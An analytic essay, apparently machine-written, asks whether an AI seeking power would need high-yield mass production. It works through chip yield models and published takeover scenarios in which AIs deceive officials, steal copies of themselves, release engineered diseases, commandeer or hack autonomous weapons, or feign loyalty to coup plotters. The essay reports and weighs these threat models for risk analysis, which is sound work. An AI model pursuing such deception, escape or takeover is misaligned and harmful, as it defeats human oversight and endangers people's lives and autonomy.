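# Whether an AI seeking power needs efficient, high-yield production

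## The disagreement, and how yield affects time and cost

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and resources, and humans cannot reverse it. This is distinct from extinction, since a takeover could leave people alive. Writers on the subject often use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that no opponent or group of opponents can stop its holder. Factories make the computers that AI systems run on, as well as robots, power plants and weapons, so any account of how an AI might gain such a lead relies on some assumption about manufacturing, often unstated.

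There are roughly two views. The first, the mass-production view, is that a decisive military or economic advantage requires producing goods reliably, in quantity, and as fast as rivals can. The second, the low-production view, is that takeover may need only crude or wasteful output, goods that already exist, or factories that someone else built. The mass-production view appeals to sceptics, who infer that an AI would need many years to become dangerous. Some people who hold it are not sceptics, because they expect AI to be extremely good at production.

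### Why factories might slow an AI down

The sceptical argument starts from how factories work. The 2022 online post *Contra EY* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. It reproduces a commenter's argument that an AI could not simply hack a factory and have it make whatever the AI wanted. No factory runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated plant needs workers to bring in raw materials, move parts between lines and test or finish the goods, and it needs physical adjustment before it can make different products. Even with the right machinery in place, a new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product.

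The post concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could stop relying on humans for its supplies. This estimate is much less well supported than the description of factories. It is based on the histories of inventions such as the submarine, LED lighting and the mRNA vaccine, and a reader objected that nobody was pressing hard for some of these at the time. Their histories are a poor guide to how fast an organisation would move if it badly wanted the result.

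An engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States gives a narrower and better-grounded estimate in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The engineer takes AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. With such AI, and even with capable humanoid robots added, the engineer expects the world's capacity for advanced chips to grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, against a baseline of 14%. Some of the delay comes from making equipment and some from learning. A chip goes through thousands of process steps that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, and many faults appear only at volume. Engineers find them by running real wafers, the silicon discs that carry chips through the plant, and a single run can take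 months. At the leading edge, this work has usually taken one to two years. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess, and it covers the whole world's capacity, not the number of chips that one hostile AI would need.

Manufacturers call this learning period the ramp. During it, a new production line goes from its first working units to its planned volume and yield, which is the share of units started that come out working. According to *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, poor understanding of the process keeps both yields and production rates low during a ramp. Running the line faster causes more defects, and every experiment takes machine time away from production.

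Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, trace low yields to the gap between a process's written recipe and how the plant actually runs it. Highly trained staff create the recipe using small batches and very fine equipment. An ordinary workforce then has to carry it out in bulk, often on machines that cannot hold the same tolerances. Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down, helps close the gap.

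From about 1991, Intel protected what its plants had learned with a rule called "copy exactly". When it ramped up production at a new plant, it used the same recipe and equipment as in the development plant, even if newer machines were on sale, and changed nothing until yields were high. Terwiesch and Xu's explanation is that each change makes some of the staff's knowledge irrelevant. An AI that stole Intel's files would have the recipe but would still have to ramp up production. In *Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng lists "irreplaceable tacit knowledge" among the reasons a superhuman AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. Terwiesch and Xu's account gives less support to "irreplaceable", because in their model a plant can rebuild lost knowledge with effort and time.

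The sceptic's case that slow ramps rule out an early takeover holds only if takeover depends on mass output. The best arguments for that premise come from people who expect automated industry to grow fast. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and calculates from US production statistics that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If output doubles every *d* years, a leader *t* years ahead produces 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much as its rival. At Binder's rate, a two-year lead means four times the production. If the leader loses one of those years to a bad ramp, it produces only twice as much.

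Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, likewise argues that fast industrial growth could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage, and that many routes to AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure controlled by AI. It also predicts that years will pass between the first perfect humanoid robots and production in the millions.

### The reply, and four claims inside it

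Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise about mass output. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they guess that AI can "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has developed something better. They write that it doesn't need to invent industrial machines when it can "just take control of industrial machines that we've already helpfully built". Existing robots could then build new, more efficient robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories could make the AI's own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

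Yudkowsky and Soares offer two supporting arguments. Humans started with nothing and built an industrial civilisation, so a more intelligent agent that starts with today's industry should find it easier to expand production. And a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has, which gives the AI an enormous workforce of minds almost at once. The copying argument is strong for design, planning and persuasion, because software needs almost no production ramp-up. It is weaker for making physical things such as metal parts and chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no quantities or dates for the robot factories.

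The reply combines four claims that can be true or false separately. Commandeering means taking control of machines, plants or forces that someone else built, and Yudkowsky and Soares assert it outright. Their point that an AI can use our computers also relies on stockpiles, which are existing goods or parts that need no new production. The other two, crude output and low yield, become relevant once the AI starts making its own machines. Crude output works but is weak, unreliable or short-lived. Low yield means that only a small share of the units work at all.

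Yield is separate from product quality. A plant that scraps four in five robot arms may still turn out excellent ones, and scrapping none does not rule out arms that fail within a month. An AI could use a warehouse full of chips even if it could never run a chip plant. If it seizes a working plant, it may find that the staff have left. If Terwiesch and Xu are right about ramps, a commandeered line should keep its yield if it goes on making the same product with the same workers, but converting it to another product starts a new ramp.

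*Contra EY* describes the supply chain behind an ordinary pencil, including graphite mines, sawmills and ships, and infers that an AI would have to replace a huge global workforce. One commenter came close to the same distinctions, replying that someone who needs only a few pencils can make them far more efficiently than by setting up that whole system. The commenter called the feasibility of making specialised equipment in small numbers a crux of the debate.

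### What low yield costs

Suppose a production line starts 1,000 units a week and its owner needs 10,000 usable units. At a yield of *Y*, the line produces 1,000 × *Y* usable units a week, so the job takes 10 ÷ *Y* weeks and uses enough material for 10,000 ÷ *Y* units.

| Yield | Sound units a week | Weeks to reach 10,000 | Units started | Units scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
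| 60% | 600 | 17 | 16,667 | 6,667 |
| 80% | 800 | 12.5 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 900 | 11 | 11,111 | 1,111 |

Each row halves the share of units wasted, from 80% in the first row to 10% in the last. Terwiesch and Xu cite a model of factory learning in which every halving takes roughly the same effort. The first halving saves this owner 33 weeks, the second about four, and the third less than two. A firm that must sell at a competitive price for years has good reason to make all three improvements, but an owner who needs 10,000 units once, and does not care what they cost, might reasonably stop after the first.

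A line with low yield therefore needs more time and material to make the same number of sound units, and its owner falls short only if one of these runs out. With a deadline of 26 weeks, the line at 20% delivers 5,200 sound units, about half of what its owner needs. With parts to start only 30,000 units, it delivers 6,000 sound ones and stops. An owner with spare machines can make up the time, since four and a half such lines produce as much as one line at 90%, but they also use four and a half times the material. Extra machines don't help once a rare component has run out.

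Real production lines differ from this calculation in two ways. First, yield changes during a ramp. If it rose steadily from 20% to 90% over 26 weeks, the owner would have the 10,000 units in week 21. Second, products take time to pass through the plant. If each unit spends 20 weeks on the line, as a chip may, the owner waits 31 weeks for the 10,000 units at 90% yield and 70 weeks at 20%. High yield is then a little over twice as fast, down from four and a half times. The delay also slows learning, because engineers wait 20 weeks to see the full effect of any change.

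### Yield on a chip line

For computer chips a simple formula links yield to size. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, begin with a chip of *n* components, each of which has the same small probability *p* of being faulty, independently of the rest. The expected number of faults per chip is λ = *np*, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events. If a single fault ruins the chip, the yield is the probability of no faults at all, which is exp(−λ). Writing *D* for the number of defects per unit area and *A* for the chip's area gives λ = *D*·*A*, and so

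*Y* = exp(−*D*·*A*).

*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives a defect density of 0.001 per square millimetre for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and 72 chips per wafer at about 814 square millimetres each. *D*·*A* is then 0.814 and the yield is 44%, or about 32 good chips per wafer. Doubling either the defect density or the chip's area would cut the yield to 20%.

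Bogdanov and colleagues note that the simple formula makes "badly pessimistic predictions" for large chips, because defects cluster. Several defects land on one chip, which a single defect would have ruined, and leave its neighbours clean. The usual correction is the negative binomial model, *Y* = (1 + λ/*a*)^(−*a*), where a smaller *a* means tighter clusters. With *a* = 1, the H100 figures give a yield of 55%. Doubling the defects lowers it to 38%, compared with 20% under the simple formula. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also prefers the negative binomial model because defects cluster.

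Designers can also make chips that tolerate faults. The American company Cerebras makes a chip of 46,225 square millimetres, almost the size of a whole wafer. At the same defect density, the simple formula puts its yield at effectively zero, but Cerebras recovers nearly full yield by building the chip from very small cores and rerouting connections around the faulty ones. In the comparison with Nvidia, defects waste at most 2.2 square millimetres of silicon on the Cerebras chip, against 361 on a wafer of H100s. What counts as a working unit therefore depends partly on what the user will accept. Accepting chips with some dead cores raises the yield but gives a cruder product. Huawei's AI chips, which Chinese plants make under export controls, are the practical test of how much a producer can compromise in this way.

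### Four questions for any case

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources required. The dispute over production needs the same treatment, and past wars and factories can supply evidence where forecasts cannot. The relevant questions are how much the task required, how soon it had to be done, what opposition it faced, and how much upkeep it needed.

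The minimum acceptable yield depends on how many units are needed and by when. Almost any scrap rate is acceptable for making 50 units, but making a million by spring requires a lower one.

Opposition can raise the quantity of equipment an AI needs, because rivals destroy some of it, and bring the deadline forward, because they build equipment of their own. Rivals may also attack the factory. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that humans would see an AI's conventional robot factories and attack them before completion. Under that threat, a slow increase in production is dangerous however large the final output. An AI that works through ordinary companies, with customers and permits, would face much less of this pressure while nobody suspected it.

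Low yield and crude output compound each other because the line must also replace machines that wear out. If each machine lasts *L* weeks, a line that delivers 200 working machines a week can keep at most 200 × *L* in service. The 20% line can therefore sustain 10,000 machines only if each lasts at least 50 weeks. If they last ten weeks, the fleet stops growing at 2,000, however long the line runs. At 90% yield, the fleet would level off at 9,000.

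The burden of upkeep depends on whether people still do the work. The same essay argues that an AI could control the world without robots by ruling over humans, and would need its own robotic infrastructure only to rule without them. An AI with that infrastructure would resemble what the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves without human labour.

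## What AI has to manufacture in published takeover scenarios

Four published accounts of how AI could seize power are detailed enough to show what somebody would have to manufacture, and when. The earliest, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity through numbers. Two others are stories. *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) follows a race between an American and a Chinese AI company, and in one of its two endings the AI kills humanity. In Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable also kills humanity. The fourth, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), covers people who use AI to seize a state, though an AI acting for itself could in principle use the same methods.

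The accounts differ most in when production happens. In some, the AI must build an arsenal before it can take control. In others, it gains control through politics or disease and needs factories only later, to stop depending on people. In still others, it takes over forces that a state has already built.

| Account | What someone has to make | Who makes it | Quantity and pace | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
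| Cold Takes, arms build-up | Robots, drones, other weapons | AI-run factories, human allies, unwitting workers | Enough to defeat everyone else; no figure | Before control |
| Forethought, secret build-out | An industrial base, then small drones | A company's robots | Thousands of drones in the example | Before control |
| AI 2027 | Robots, factories, weapons | Paid human workers, then robots | A million robots a month within a year | After political capture, before the open attack |
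| Sable story | A disease, then humanoid robots, then molecular machines | Human laboratories, then automated factories | No figure for robots; molecular machines may double hourly | Mostly after the disease has broken human resistance |
| Forethought, three other military routes | Nothing new | The state has already equipped its forces | Perhaps the equivalent of a few battalions | No new production |

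### Building an arsenal first

Karnofsky's argument begins by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for one year each. Such a workforce would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. This workforce requires no new manufacturing, because the computers already exist when training ends.

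People could still switch those computers off. Karnofsky therefore supposes that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. From there they might build overwhelming quantities of arms, disable or take control of most other people's equipment, or develop an extremely powerful weapon. Only the arms build-up needs output on the scale of a national arms industry, and he gives no quantities or dates for it.

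People do much of the work in this account. Companies create huge numbers of AIs and connect them to robots and weapons because it is profitable. Human allies rent servers and buy property for the AIs, some in return for money or promises, others because the AIs have deceived or threatened them. Other workers may build robots without knowing that the AIs can take control of the machines.

Karnofsky's most important assumption about production is that a vast supply of skilled thinking, housed on "a relatively modest amount of property", can become military power before anyone stops it. The best objection is that a new weapon also needs precision plants, particular raw materials, long testing and know-how that staff gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and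 fit out. Adding researchers may not help much. Scientists publish over 100 times as many articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet it is hard to show that science or the economy now advances faster.

These examples count more against some plans than others. The F-35 and the Gerald R. Ford are among the most complicated machines made, and crude drones need far less development. An AI that took over existing equipment would need no new weapon. The publishing figures are weak evidence about AI, because copies of an AI could work faster than human scientists and share what they learn almost at once. The objection is strongest for new kinds of weapon, where the AI would have to run experiments to find facts that nobody yet knows.

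The headquarters would also be vulnerable. Karnofsky expects it to gain enough destructive power and enough human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. But governments can do a small country great harm without attacking it, by freezing its bank accounts and blocking its shipments. A site that builds robots needs motors, chips and metals from outside, so a blockade could stop production unless the site had already stockpiled them.

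Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that secret rearmament is practically impossible today. Building a significant military force takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and shut it down. In their account, AI changes this by automating the design work and the physical labour, which leaves no workers who could reveal the project.

In one published scenario, a company automates its own AI research, replaces its employees and raises trillions of dollars. It builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack key officials. Thousands of drones then patrol the capital.

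The last step fits the low-production view, because a few thousand drones is a small order and a company that rich could scrap four out of every five and still have enough. The earlier steps fit the mass-production view, because the company has to win customers and investors by making good robots cheaply and in quantity. It can do this openly, since only the eventual use of the factories is secret.

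The illustration's most important assumption is that the company can automate physical work so fully that it needs hardly any people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists some of what this would take. Robots and chips have to replace the workers, and making them requires chip plants, refined silicon, machine tools, dies, and materials for the robots' parts. The system also needs a great deal of energy, and roads and bridges to move goods. Suppliers would see how large the company was becoming, even if they did not know what its chief executive intended.

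A government would see it too, and in the illustration the government acts before the coup begins. The plan therefore works only if the factories can switch from commercial goods to weapons faster than the government can respond. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that such capacity could be "rapidly converted into military force" but do not say how long this would take.

### Taking control first and building factories later

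An AI that wanted to do without people would have to replace miners, metalworkers, chip makers, assembly workers and the people who repair the power grid. At first this would need more human industry, because people would have to build the robots that replaced them. It would take years and be hard to hide, and other developers could train rival AIs in the meantime. Until it can manage alone, a hostile AI therefore has the same reason as a friendly one to cooperate with people, who already maintain its computers in return for useful work. Some sceptics conclude that a rational AI would rather keep cooperating than replace people, but in both AI 2027 and the Sable story, the AI depends on people for years and replaces them only after they have lost the ability to stop it.

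In AI 2027, the American company has 400,000 copies of a superhuman AI called Agent-5 by November 2027. The next month, senior politicians and military leaders begin consulting it directly, and it gains influence by giving good advice, lobbying and trading favours. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. If takeover means control that humans cannot reverse, it happens around then, before the AI has any robot industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

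Production begins in 2028, with the support of the US and Chinese governments. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same claim about the US in Beijing. Each country sets up special economic zones where AI plans the work and officials waive regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. They work voluntarily, but the AI has deceived them and their governments about its aims.

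The zones use most of their new capacity to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. Without outside trade, their economy would double in about a year, compared with about 20 years for the human economy today. Trade with the human economy makes it grow even faster.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many robots the zones make in the 18 months before the AI attacks humanity in mid-2030. Starting from a million a month, they make about 32 million if output doubles every year, or about 43 million if it doubles every eight months. A robot that worked around the clock would put in roughly four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, so 43 million could do the work of perhaps 180 million people, which is under 4% of the world's working-age population. The AI would not need most human jobs done, such as teaching or growing food, but it would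 need mines, power stations, chip plants and everything that supplies them. Whether 43 million robots could run all this depends heavily on how much better they are than people at the work.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China build new drones and missiles, but their AIs make a deal instead of fighting. In 2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons and the survivors with drones, which takes far less production than the special economic zones can provide. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. The AI therefore has to wait for mass production before it can kill people and survive, but when people lose control depends on its political influence.

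The scenario's boldest claim about manufacturing is that the zones go from producing no robots to producing a million a month within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics' concerns that limits such as scarce computing power may slow AI research, and that factory construction and regulation may slow the automation of the economy. AI 2027 disputes the limit on research, because smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently. That argument doesn't apply to building factories or increasing their output, for which the scenario relies on waived regulations, the conversion of existing plants and superintelligent management. Even Forethought's research note on industrial growth allows years for a production increase of this kind.

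If the factory ramp-up took ten years instead of one, people would still be running the power stations and chip plants in the late 2030s. The AI would have to keep its hold on politics through several elections, any leaks about its real aims, and competition from new AIs. In the published story, it has to keep that hold for about two and a half years. Slow factories would not by themselves prevent a takeover by persuasion, but they would give people much longer to notice and respond. If people could still take back control during those years, the takeover would not really have happened in December 2027.

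The forecast dates have changed more than once. Kokotajlo's median date for an explosive acceleration in AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a longer forecast, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly more that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

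All these revisions concern how soon AI can automate software work or reach superintelligence, not how fast factories can grow afterwards. The AI Futures Project still expects rapid industrial growth. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that even under this plan, growth would be roughly a doubling every year.

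The Sable story starts with much less industry. In SuperSummary's chapter guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself and obtains 2,000 graphics processors (the chips that AI runs on), 1% of the number its developer used to test it. Over the following months it earns money, recruits people and promotes robotics research, and a human intermediary installs some advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Even with these robots, Sable has no industry of its own and still depends on people to maintain its infrastructure.

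Roughly half a year into the story, a disease designed by Sable spreads around the world. Patients need individual treatments, which copies of Sable design, so Sable can choose whom to save. Humanity devotes every graphics processor to running these copies. Nobody has to manufacture more computers for Sable, because people hand over the existing ones to stay alive. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population has died and resistance to automation has disappeared. A year later, factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead workers.

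Robots come too late in this story to help Sable gain power, but they have to keep the economy going as people die. When Sable releases the disease, it is not yet self-sufficient in the sense Cotra uses in Asterisk, so it needs many people to stay alive.

Replacing a tenth of the world's working-age population, about 500 million people, would take about ten years if factories made a million robots a month, as in AI 2027, and each robot did the work of four people. Sable's story allows far less time, so Sable has to choose who survives, preserving the workers who keep data centres and their suppliers running and leaving many other jobs unfilled.

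This selection of essential workers is the most important production assumption in the middle of the story. The objection is that nobody has a reliable list of them. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, their suppliers need suppliers of their own, and a plant can stop because it lacks a component from a firm that nobody considered important. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that few if any robots have the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or underground cables, or to replace failing servers. A reader replied that this would soon change, but robots that can do this work would have to be available in large numbers, not only as demonstrations, before too many skilled workers died.

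The end of the story needs a different kind of production. About three years after its training, Sable works out how to improve its own intelligence and quickly becomes superintelligent. It then takes about a week to develop factories a few nanometres across, which resemble the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells but can make stronger structures. Later versions copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour, using common elements from the air.

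With machines like these, yield would hardly matter. Starting from a millionth of a gram, machines that doubled every hour would reach about 280 tonnes in two days. If only one new copy in five worked, the number of working machines would grow by 20% an hour and double about every 3.8 hours. Reaching 280 tonnes would then take between seven and eight days, assuming that the working machines last and raw material is plentiful. A car factory with the same yield would fall far behind its competitors, but self-copying machines can make up for most of their failures by continuing to copy.

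The hard part is getting the first machine to work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experiments at this scale can be very fast, because molecules move only tiny distances, and that Sable can run many at once. The best objection is that somebody or something also has to prepare each batch, measure the result and find out why it failed, using ordinary laboratory equipment until the new machines can take over. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, so Sable would have to discover the necessary science as well as apply it. It could do this in a week only if it could predict most of the results before running the experiments.

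In *Resources for Part II*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that many paths lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once. The supplement describes the ending as their actual best guess about what is physically possible.

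The faster version needs no factories full of humanoid robots, so the objections about replacing workers don't apply to it. It also gives Sable three fewer years to learn about the physical world and gather equipment. Almost everything would then depend on developing molecular machines quickly in human-built laboratories.

### Taking over existing forces

In three of the four military routes in Forethought's coup report, the people seizing power don't need to manufacture anything, because a state has already put fully autonomous robots and drones into its armed forces. A leader might have the authority to order them to carry out a coup, their developer might have made them secretly loyal to someone else, or an attacker might hack them. The report also covers conventional coups and the gradual removal of limits on a leader's power. These need no robots, and AI helps mainly with strategy and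 persuasion.

A takeover could require only a small number of machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so an equivalent force might be a few thousand armed robots. That is far fewer than the zones in AI 2027 produce, and the plotters would not have to pay for them.

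Someone still has to manufacture the robots. The state buys them because it fears falling behind other countries, and its suppliers bear the costs of low yields and slow production ramps. The plotters cannot act until enough of the armed forces is automated, so a slow ramp would still delay the coup. But it would not give them away, as it would if they owned the factory.

The report assumes that armed forces will deploy autonomous weapons widely and leave a large share of them open to control by one person or one AI. Competition could push governments to do this, especially during a crisis. But governments can buy from several suppliers and require more than one official to approve important orders, as the report recommends. These precautions would reduce the number of weapons that any one plotter could command without reducing the number in service.

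A more basic objection is that past coups may be a poor comparison. A few battalions were enough in those coups because other units stayed out of the fight, often believing the coup had already succeeded. Soldiers might be much less willing to stand aside for machines that had openly turned against human rule. If they resisted, the AI would need enough force to fight the rest of the army, and enough fuel, ammunition and repairs to keep fighting. It could avoid some of this resistance by acting through a human leader whose orders seemed legitimate. The low figure is therefore more convincing for a coup led by a human than for an open revolt by AI.

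Taking over one country is also less than taking over the world. The report argues that very rapid AI progress could give the leading country extreme dominance, so whoever seized it could eventually control the rest. Production may matter again at this stage, because other countries would still have their own armies and industries. But the new rulers would have the leading country's factories and would no longer need to hide what they were making.

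A human-led coup might also end with AI in control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that plotters could rely on AI systems that were only pretending to share their aims and might later seize power for themselves. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would make this easy, because they would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. The commenter conceded that if AI seized a country and then handed power back to the person who ordered the coup, this would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

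## RAND's study of extinction, and the reply that control comes first

In AI 2027, the AI kills people only after it has won over their governments. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, leaves politics aside. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed, and what it would need.

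RAND's researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing counterexample would have refuted it. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) explains the hypothesis by arguing that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have.

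The study counted only human extinction. It excluded global catastrophes and the collapse of society because even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers, and wanted to know how it would happen. Such estimates are still common. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction.

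### What each route would need

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. These make very different demands on production.

Nine countries already hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, lists three ways AI might cause their use. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive the officials who can order a launch, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction in any of these three ways.

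The main obstacle is the size of the stockpile. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill nearly 700,000, many of them in villages far from any other target. Vermeer adds that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. An AI that uses the existing stockpile doesn't need a factory, but if 12,000 warheads are too few, somebody has to manufacture more.

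A pathogen multiplies by itself, so the number of people it reaches depends very little on how much anyone manufactures. The RAND team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but would not rule it out. The hardest part would come late, when the AI had to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It would need human helpers or versatile robots for this, just as the people who run power stations and data centres were dying. The RAND authors expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI could start a pandemic with very little manufacturing, but to kill everyone it would probably need a robot workforce built beforehand.

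The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group that warns the public about threats to human survival, objects that an AI could hire or persuade people instead of using robots. This objection is good for the early steps, when helpers need not know what they are part of, but poor for the last steps, when they would be among the few people left and would have strong reason to stop.

Heating the planet is the one route to extinction that needs heavy industry from the start. Vermeer does not think ordinary carbon dioxide emissions could cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation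 of its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

Vermeer points out that this is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year. The comparison shows that the quantity is physically possible, but a large industry makes that plastic openly, for paying customers. An AI would have to run chemical production on a similar scale while hiding the purpose and effects from international monitors.

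The RAND team also considered combinations. One method could kill people whom another had missed, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This matters most for the conclusion about nuclear weapons, because twelve thousand warheads are too few to kill everyone but might be enough to attack the survivors of another catastrophe.

The authors conclude that in every case an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four, though somebody might plausibly build an AI that had them, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends measures such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases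 and watching more closely for pandemics, which would also help against other dangers.

### If the AI already rules

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later that RAND had set the AI the wrong task. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength and disable enough of the opposition that the rest give up. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the online discussion that followed, a defender added that low technology would be enough, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as happened in many past genocides. The AI would also have no need to hurry if people could never regain control.

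The Observatory also complains that RAND examined only three methods and that nobody can predict what method a much more intelligent AI would choose. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis, because three methods cannot represent all possible ones, but it does not show that an easier method exists or that such a method would need less production.

The argument about control is stronger, because extinction and takeover have different requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. People could lose power permanently without any disaster if they handed over more and more decisions and could no longer realistically take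 them back.

Surveys often combine extinction and loss of control in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected people to survive under AI rule could give the same answer as one who expected them all to die. RAND's findings bear directly only on extinction.

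| | Sudden extinction | Takeover | Extinction after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | Enough to reach everyone, including isolated groups | Enough to defeat resistance or keep it from forming | Enough to reach everyone, but in stages |
| By when | Before survivors can hide or recover | Before people or rival AIs can stop it | No fixed date while control lasts |
| Opposition | Almost everyone, once the attack is visible | Governments, armies and rivals, unless they cooperate | Weak, if organised resistance has already failed |
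| Upkeep | Machines must soon run without people | People can keep doing the work | People work until machines replace them |

The heating route shows how much a deadline matters. If it took 300 million tonnes of gas, an AI that had to finish in ten years would need to make 30 million tonnes a year. Over a century, it would need to make about three million tonnes a year, plus a little more to replace gas that had broken down. An AI that already ruled would also not have to hide the factories.

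RAND's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident is also weaker if an AI has already taken control. The conclusion is reasonable while people can see the damage and act on it. If they could not, an AI's industry might heat the planet or take over farmland because the AI had other uses for energy and land. The AI could then cause extinction without having the objective of killing anyone, but it would need industry on an enormous scale.

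### How the AI gained power

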